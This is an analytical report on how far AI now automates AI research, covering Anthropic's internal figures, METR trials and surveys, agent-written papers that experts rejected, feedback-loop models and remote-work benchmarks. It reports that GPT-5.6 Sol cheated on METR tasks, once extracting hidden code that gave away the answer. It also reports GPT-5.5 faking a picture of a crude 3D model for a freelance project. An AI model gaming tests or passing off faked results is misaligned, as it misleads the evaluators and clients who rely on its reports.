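Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Written records are a particular weakness because they may show that Claude completed an analysis but not that a researcher spent an hour finding the error in it. Such a bias, if constant, could make the 26% figure too high, but it would have inflated the February figure too, so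 it can't easily explain the rise.

### Why the share and the pace can differ

The share of work that AI leads could rise sharply without doubling the pace of progress. If Claude's 26% of the work took no human time, people would have 74% of their old workload and could finish everything about 1.35 times faster (1/0.74). To double their output, they would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times faster. Even doubled output would not double the pace of research, because the company would have the same number of chips.

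One reader of Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because AI changes what a company chooses to do. For example, a team that used to do 74 tasks might add 26 minor ones and leave them all to Claude. Claude would then lead 26% of the team's work without speeding up the original 74 tasks.

New bottlenecks can also offset some of the gain. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote more code, people struggled to review it quickly enough. The company now uses Claude to review code too, and estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. By that estimate, it would have missed the other two thirds, which may be a reason to keep human reviewers for now.

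Research can also speed up while AI leads almost none of it. METR's estimate of faster progress begins in October 2025, four months before the first AL4 figure, which was still under 1%. Non-AI causes probably contributed at that stage. But even a year later, Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly through AI assistance rather than work AI did entirely by itself. Two thirds of the company's research is at AL3, where people direct Claude closely, and gains there could speed up progress considerably without raising the share that Claude leads.

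### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a much higher milestone in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has every interface available to a person working virtually, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, and its owner can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

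Powerful AI and the junior researcher in Anthropic's old threshold both work through a computer, so they differ in skill, speed and numbers. An AI that led tasks at AL4 in every field would have much of the independence Amodei describes, but it could still lack the judgement of a Nobel Prize winner. If AI research is one of the relevant fields, powerful AI would probably be at least a SAR, and the range of fields it covers makes it closer to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

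Neither definition describes an AI equivalent to an ordinary remote worker. The old threshold covered only research at Anthropic, and powerful AI would be far more capable than most employers require. An AI could do a competent accountant's job without meeting either definition.

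## Outside tests of the step from coder to researcher

OpenAI and Anthropic measure their own research, mostly with their own records, staff and models. Outsiders see much less of that work, but they can run their own tests. In the most direct test, AI agents did the engineering for two research projects and then wrote papers that experts rejected. Other outside evidence concerns how much AI speeds up programmers and whether it helps researchers enough to keep progress accelerating.

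### Two unpublished questions

A test of research ability needs a question without a public answer, because an agent could otherwise remember the answer or look it up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

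Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". It avoids some problems with the usual methods. Automatic scoring works only when there is a predefined metric to improve, which excludes most open-ended research. Anonymous peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

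The first question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a certain kind of model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers for those data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for chips, and full web access. The original researchers helped set these budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

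The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they did none of the research engineering. This surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Still, these were academic projects, and one agent's final attempt was a nine-hour experiment on three chips. They don't show that agents could replace the coders at an AI company, and OpenAI's agents were still failing at most of its inference coding in October.

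### Why the authors rejected the papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality scored 2 ("Reject") and the paper on the alarm scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had hand-picked five traits and that its results did not extend to ten traits. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. Africa also saw no use for the method, since an existing one worked just as well in a fair comparison.

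Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the second paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The alarm the agent proposed instead largely repeated earlier work.

Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one in the remaining days. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

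Each agent could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they seem to have treated fatal objections like minor ones.

If AI reviewers can recognise good research, companies could use their verdicts to train better researchers. That would ease Kokotajlo and Lifland's worry that there are no reliable answers to grade against when training research taste. However, both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers can distinguish good research from bad or would simply reject everything.

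It is also unclear how much of the failure came from a lack of research taste. The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or got stuck on their first conclusions. The agents also forgot instructions and misjudged how much time they had, and more training on long projects might fix both. Those problems might only briefly delay the step from coder to researcher, but poor judgement about what to try next might take much longer to fix.

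### What two cases can show

Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If agents succeeded on 30% of such questions, they would fail twice in a row about half the time. Even with a 78% success rate, they would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. Two failures alone are therefore little evidence of how often agents can do research. The reviews are more informative, because neither paper came close to acceptance and both failed in similar ways.

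The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews, but outsiders can't read the agent's paper on the alarm because the original paper is still private. The study also has no human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a good researcher with only six days might have failed too, but probably wouldn't have left half the budget unspent, as the agent did.

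To check whether the result depended on one model or its software, the team gave the question about the alarm to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, which the first agent had mostly done without. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. The check makes a software fault a less likely explanation, but it covers only one question, and Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the original authors for this run.

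Stronger models have come out since then. The team couldn't properly test Fable 5, the strongest Anthropic model of the time, because Anthropic limits its ability to do frontier AI research. The study is therefore evidence that a gap between coding and research existed in mid-2026, but not of how long the gap will last. The gap may also matter less than it seems to, because if most progress at AI companies comes from improving well-defined metrics, agents that fail at open-ended questions could still speed up that progress a great deal.

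### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of AI's effect on programmers, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In the study, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

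The programmers used early-2025 tools, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown provides almost no evidence about today's agents. Their error in judging their own speed is more lasting evidence. They believed AI cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 and were wrong even about whether it helped.

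In August 2025 METR, which had run the first trial, began a larger one with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten programmers who had taken part before now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, making them 1.22 times as fast as without it. The new recruits took 4% less time, making them 1.04 times as fast. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

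METR considers even these estimates unreliable because so many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI makes five of them four times faster but doesn't help with the rest. Using AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 62.5. But if the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, and that programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

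Agents also made it harder to tell how many hours a task took, because a programmer may start an agent on one task and do something else while it runs. METR has considered shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks itself. Banning some participants from using AI at all would stop them from picking tasks to suit the rules, but even fewer people would agree to take part.

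### Speed and value

Surveys avoid these difficulties, but they measure what people believe. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

Both answers can be true. Suppose someone who used to finish ten tasks a month now finishes 30. If each of the 20 extra tasks is worth a third as much as one of the original ten, the month's work is worth about 1.7 times as much as before. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a long time but isn't important to the project.

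METR doubts even the answers about value. Its own employees, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also isn't representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

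Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time it was slowing down the programmers in the first trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the comparison is a reason to treat the respondents' estimates with caution.

The trial doesn't provide a correction factor for other surveys. Dividing by 1.5 would reduce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to about 2.7, but nobody knows whether the error grows or shrinks as AI improves. METR advises AI companies to ask how much more valuable the work has become, and to ask managers or people who study productivity, since employees may be less objective. Repeating the same questions over time would also help, because a constant bias would distort the trend less than the individual estimates.

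### A feedback loop that is not yet strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which people and AI find better algorithms. These algorithms, together with training compute, produce a more capable AI, which helps find the next ones. The acceleration sustains itself only if, with no extra people or chips, the AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Their condition is a product of three quantities:

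(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. At that return, effort has to double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep the pace of improvement steady.

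The last quantity, estimated at 6.5, comes from the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that value, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For research effort to double over those 4.5 points, each point has to raise it by roughly 15%, the threshold mentioned at the start.

There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining quantity, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. If AI gave engineers no gain then and a fourfold gain by spring 2026, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. On this estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, and progress would slow unless the company added people or chips.

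The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on answers from Anthropic's staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think very likely overstate the gain, and it treats engineers' productivity as all of research effort, which also includes chips. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%. The estimate also has a slight mismatch, because the staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview but the score is for Opus 4.8.

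But the average may understate the effect of recent points. If the first 8 of the 16 points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, the last 8 would account for the remaining 3.3-fold gain, or about 15% per point, which is roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. They use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a tenfold estimate for the whole process of building a model. Changing only that figure would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their own estimate of 9%. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much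 faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the data, but either side of the threshold is plausible.

The loop might also speed up only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a program run faster, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could speed up progress in narrow abilities without much effect on broad ones. Even narrow progress might come in spurts. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, and after that further progress depends on other parts of the system. The rejected papers are consistent with AI speeding up only some kinds of progress, because the agents did well when a computer could check the result and badly when a person had to judge it.

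The calculation leaves out one way the loop can strengthen. More capable AI earns companies more money, which they use to buy more chips and data. This already happens, so progress can keep accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not sustain the acceleration.

### METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Kirgis and colleagues used for their second check, would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

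METR had planned to measure the model's time horizon, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
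| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its verdict on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. The verdict is believable, since full automation is a very high bar and the model failed when given a single research question, but it is less independent than it might appear.

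METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a similar pattern across the leading companies. Their agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement. None of this rules out a large speed-up with people still directing the research, such as the one METR later estimated at Anthropic.

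### Measured speed-ups and the multiplier of 5

AI 2027 assumes that a superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times faster. Most measured speed-ups are much smaller, but most of them are for something other than software progress. The table also includes an inference by Kwa (2026) from the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

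| Evidence | Result | Comparable figure in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Coding tasks at 0.84 times normal speed | Coding 100 times faster |
| METR's second trial, from August 2025 | Coding tasks at 1.04 or 1.22 times normal speed | Coding 100 times faster |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable | None |
| Kwa's inference, 2026 | Researchers' output more than doubled | None |
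| The AI Futures Project's reading of METR's work at Anthropic, November 2026 | AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times faster | Multiplier of 5, after conversion |

The trials measured how long coding tasks take, so their results should be compared with the 100-fold faster coding that AI 2027 assumes, not with its fivefold speedup in research. A survey answer of 2 also doesn't mean that AI is two fifths of the way to the superhuman coder, because in Kwa's eight-parameter model, doubling researchers' labour makes research at most about 1.27 times faster.

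Only the figure for Anthropic describes the pace of progress itself. If software supplies half of normal progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a progress multiplier of about 2.4. This can be compared with AI 2027's multiplier of 5, although it is an estimate for one company and relies on evidence that outsiders can't see. The lower figure doesn't count against AI 2027, because the 5 applies to an AI that can do all the coding, and no company claims to have one.

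Most of the multiplier of 5 is supposed to come from using chips better, and little from the hours saved on coding. The programmers in METR's trials were maintaining open-source software and had no experiments waiting for chips, so even a perfect trial of that kind would not test the largest part of the multiplier.

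## Is frontier AI research remote, screen-based work?

None of the ladders requires robotics to replace an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner's reason is that researchers can do their whole job virtually, and the other forecasters mostly take this for granted. People do almost all frontier AI research on a screen, and the main exception is repairing hardware, which a small staff can handle. But much of the on-screen work also depends on other people or on scarce chips, and some of the tasks that look hardest to automate need only a computer.

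### A dozen tasks

Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, to break jobs into tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. One is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which, as Epoch AI points out, could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Three researchers writing in Epoch AI's newsletter therefore compiled the list of more than sixty tasks mentioned at the start. They grouped the tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle, and split any task whose parts AI would probably automate at very different times.

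Physical work is most likely to appear in the category for running experiments and deployed models, though most of the work there is still software work. The category covers watching training runs and fixing problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and keeping the service that customers use reliable.

The list describes how people do research now, and an AI could skip some of the tasks. For instance, it might not need to write memos if it could share results with other AIs another way. It could also make progress in ways that no list of human tasks would include.

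Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers in 2024. Two of them expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Another called a 20% to 50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. The optimists have turned out to be closer, since two years later agents did all the engineering for the projects studied by Kirgis and colleagues. All eight expected automation to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. The obstacles they named were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty, none of which a robot would help with.

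The table sorts eleven tasks from Owen's interviews and one from Epoch AI's post by what they need besides a computer. The sorting is this report's own, and several tasks could reasonably be sorted differently. The last column gives Owen's summary of how easily AI could automate the broader kind of work each task belongs to.

| Task | What it needs | Ease of automation, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
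| Writing code for an experiment | Only a computer | Easier |
| Reproducing an error and finding its cause | Only a computer | Easier |
| Checking logs during a training run | Only a computer | Easier |
| Making a program use less computing power or memory | Only a computer | Unclear |
| Thinking of ways to improve a system | Only a computer | Harder |
| Interpreting whether results confirm a hypothesis | Only a computer | Harder |
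| Choosing a research direction | A computer and authority over a team | Harder |
| Prioritising experiments | A computer and agreement with others who want the same chips | Unclear |
| Allocating compute | A computer and authority over the chips | Unclear |
| Creating a dataset | A computer and, for some data, many people | Easier |
| Deciding whether to scale up a new training method | A computer and a large share of the chips | Not rated |
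| Tracing and repairing hardware faults | A computer for the diagnosis and someone on site for the repair | Unclear |

Half of the tasks need only a computer, and they include some of the easiest and some of the hardest to automate. Checking logs and interpreting a result are both computer work, but interpretation requires deep reasoning about a situation nobody has met before. Owen's ratings are two years old, but a later result is consistent with them. OpenAI's agents have done best at monitoring training runs, which Owen had rated among the easier kinds of work to automate.

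### Where a screen is not enough

Large clusters of chips break down constantly. Since 2018, Meta has identified distinct types of failure in disks, processors, memory, switches and networks (Meta, 2025). Software handles much of the disruption. *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* describes two clusters, of about 16,000 and 8,000 chips, whose software checks that each job is running on healthy hardware and can restart it on different machines. A technician can replace the faulty part later.

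Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 16,000 chips would lose about nine a day, so restarting jobs by hand would be a serious nuisance. But if each repair took ten days, only about 0.5% of the chips would be out of service at any time, and doubling the repair time would take only another 0.5% out of service. If repairs stopped altogether, about 18% of the chips would have failed after a year. So a company would still need technicians, but an AI could do all of the research while a few people looked after the machines. Building new data centres takes far more physical labour, but a progress multiplier excludes that work because it holds the supply of chips nearly constant.

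Some research also needs data from people, such as ratings of a model's answers. The people who supply them can often work from home, so what the company is waiting for is their time. AI could replace some of them, but an experiment in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how this can go wrong. The organisation has AI agents attempt real freelance projects and asks human judges whether a client would accept the results. It also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the people's overall pass rate on older models. On newer models the AI judge was far too generous:

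| Model | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge would have to open the 3D model to notice the fake, and agents are still bad at operating 3D software.

The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. A company comparing two training methods mostly needs to know which is better, so it could use an AI judge for routine comparisons and ask people to check absolute quality now and then. Training a model on the AI judge's verdicts would be riskier, because the model might learn to make better fakes. The need for human data therefore slows automation in fields where quality is hard to check, but it has little effect on tasks such as making a program run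 faster.

Deciding who gets compute differs because the obstacle is authority. An AI could compare all the proposals and recommend an allocation, but managers could still insist on making the decision. Two days of human deliberation would add about 2% to the time a three-month training run takes, but would be far longer than a one-hour experiment. A company could give its AIs a compute budget for small experiments and require human approval only for the largest runs. If managers insisted on approving everything, they would slow research a great deal.

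Researchers also learn from one another in ways that leave no record. Two of Owen's eight participants stressed the importance of organising large training runs, which is poorly documented in published research. Owen found that many details of this work are missing from AI models' training data, though it was unclear whether this was a major obstacle. AIs inside a company can read its code and messages, which should give them much of this knowledge, but they would miss what people say at a whiteboard unless someone recorded it. I expect this to slow the first automated researchers rather than stop them, since a company could start writing more down.

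Hiring policies give a rough indication of how much the office matters. In 2025 job advertisements, Anthropic asked staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time, and OpenAI described a hybrid arrangement with three days a week in the office. Frontier research was therefore not fully remote at either company, but people could do a good deal of it elsewhere. The policies don't show why the companies want people in the office. If the reason is security, it hardly applies to an AI that already runs on the company's own chips. If the reason is quick conversations, an AI would need some substitute, though copies of one model can exchange information much faster than people can.

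Waiting for experiments limits how much an AI can speed up research, but it doesn't prevent automation, because human researchers have to wait too. In the two clusters described above, a single job can run for up to seven days.

### Remote worker or researcher first?

If AI research is a remote job, an AI that can do every remote job can also do AI research, so the automated researcher can't arrive later than that AI. It can easily arrive after an AI that does only *most* remote jobs, because AI researchers are a tiny fraction of remote workers. Much of the disagreement about the order depends on whether a forecaster takes "remote worker" to mean an AI that can do all remote jobs or most of them.

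Erdil and Barnett, in the Epoch AI article discussed earlier, argue that research requires such a broad range of abilities that AI may automate most other labour first. A researcher has to write code, read charts, keep track of months of failed attempts and work with colleagues. An AI with all of those abilities should also be able to do many less demanding jobs. The rejected papers from Kirgis and colleagues fit this view, because the agents had the engineering skill for research but lacked other abilities it requires.

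Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI companies have strong incentives to automate their own research, that they have plenty of data about it, and that it is cognitive work. The last point is a good reason to expect AI research to be automated before plumbing, but not before accounting, which is just as cognitive. The case for expecting it before accounting has to rest on incentives and data. The incentives are plainly strong, but while data are plentiful for code, they are scarce for research taste.

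Studies of exposure to AI mostly support Kokotajlo and Lifland's point about physical work. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O*NET tasks on features such as how much data exists and how much the work relies on unwritten knowledge. Jobs in management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed, and jobs in maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. If "general labour" includes building houses, the automated researcher will probably come before automated general labour.

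In a survey that Owen cites, AI researchers broadly agreed that their own occupation is among the harder ones to automate fully. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, but individual answers ranged from years to centuries, and other wordings of the question produced different dates. People may also overestimate how special their own job is. The survey is still compatible with Schaal's index, because a job can be highly exposed compared with farming and also be one of the last computer-based jobs that AI can do completely.

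The gap between the two milestones may also be short. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers make more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. The preliminary results gave little evidence that AI's abilities surge suddenly on small groups of tasks. If AI keeps improving on most text-based work at once, research and other office jobs could be automated at about the same time. But these tasks are smaller than whole jobs, and broad improvement wouldn't necessarily include research taste.

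### What freelance projects show

The best-known test of remote work is the Remote Labor Index, which Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

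That rate has risen extraordinarily quickly. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects at launch and 15.8% by July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the ranking of 10 November:

| Model | Company | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 21.3% |
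| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 17.9% |
| Gemini Argon 4 | Google | 17.1% |

Some of the rise since launch came from giving agents better tools and bigger budgets. At launch each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for the expensive Fable 5, and had added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for improvement. An agent that spent the full $150 would cost only a quarter less than the median freelancer charged.

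The Center for AI Safety reports that the pass rate has been doubling every three months and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen notes that the doubling can't continue for long, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The ratio of passes to failures has no such limit, and it rose about 27-fold between October 2025 and November 2026. At the same pace, the best agent would pass 90% of projects by about the end of summer 2027. Most of the AI Futures Project's recent dates for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) are also in 2027, so simple extrapolation doesn't show whether agents would reach 90% before or after SAR arrives. The extrapolation is also shaky, because only one model has scored above 22% and the test changed during that period.

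On the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that took people longer, which makes it hard to use time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do remote work in general. An agent may fail to transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but take only minutes to finish a piece of digital art that would take a person hours. Time horizons work better within a single field such as coding, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI.

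An AI with a high score on the index would still fall short of a remote worker. The index leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients or whose results take a long time to judge, and it covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the site where the freelancers were found. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to track practical usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is before they can start it.

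AI does less well in tests at an employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is much more positive about Fable 5.2, which designed working games for a tiny keyboard from a single request. It calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but finds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. It is easier for a model to produce one impressive result from an open-ended request than to meet an employer's standard every time.

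Many of the remaining failures have nothing to do with AI research. Agents still struggle to keep a building consistent across many linked drawings and 3D views. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an agent asked to move an article from one website to another handled the footnotes badly, and the researcher who tried it gave a 50% chance that AI would manage the whole task by mid-2028. An AI company could build an excellent automated researcher without solving either problem, and its AI might still choose poor experiments even if it solved both.

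Kokotajlo and Lifland's order seems more likely to me if a remote worker means an AI that can do almost everything, because that AI would have to master many unusual jobs that AI companies have little reason to work on first. Erdil and Barnett's order is more plausible if the AI only has to be competent at most office work, because that standard is lower and the freelance scores are rising fast.

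### How much work is remote

Dingel and Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs, which paid 46% of all wages, entirely from home. They used O*NET surveys to exclude occupations that require, for example, working outdoors or operating vehicles. If the AI Futures Project's test for a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) covers the same jobs, an AI that could automate 95% of remote work could do about 35% of all American jobs. According to One Useful Thing, using a computer is "just one task among many" in most jobs.

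Dingel and Neiman measured where people can work during a pandemic, so their estimate doesn't distinguish easy jobs from difficult ones. Software wouldn't need a robot to do either AI research or invoice processing, but an invoice usually has a right answer that someone can check the same day, whereas researchers may never find out whether a research direction was a good one.
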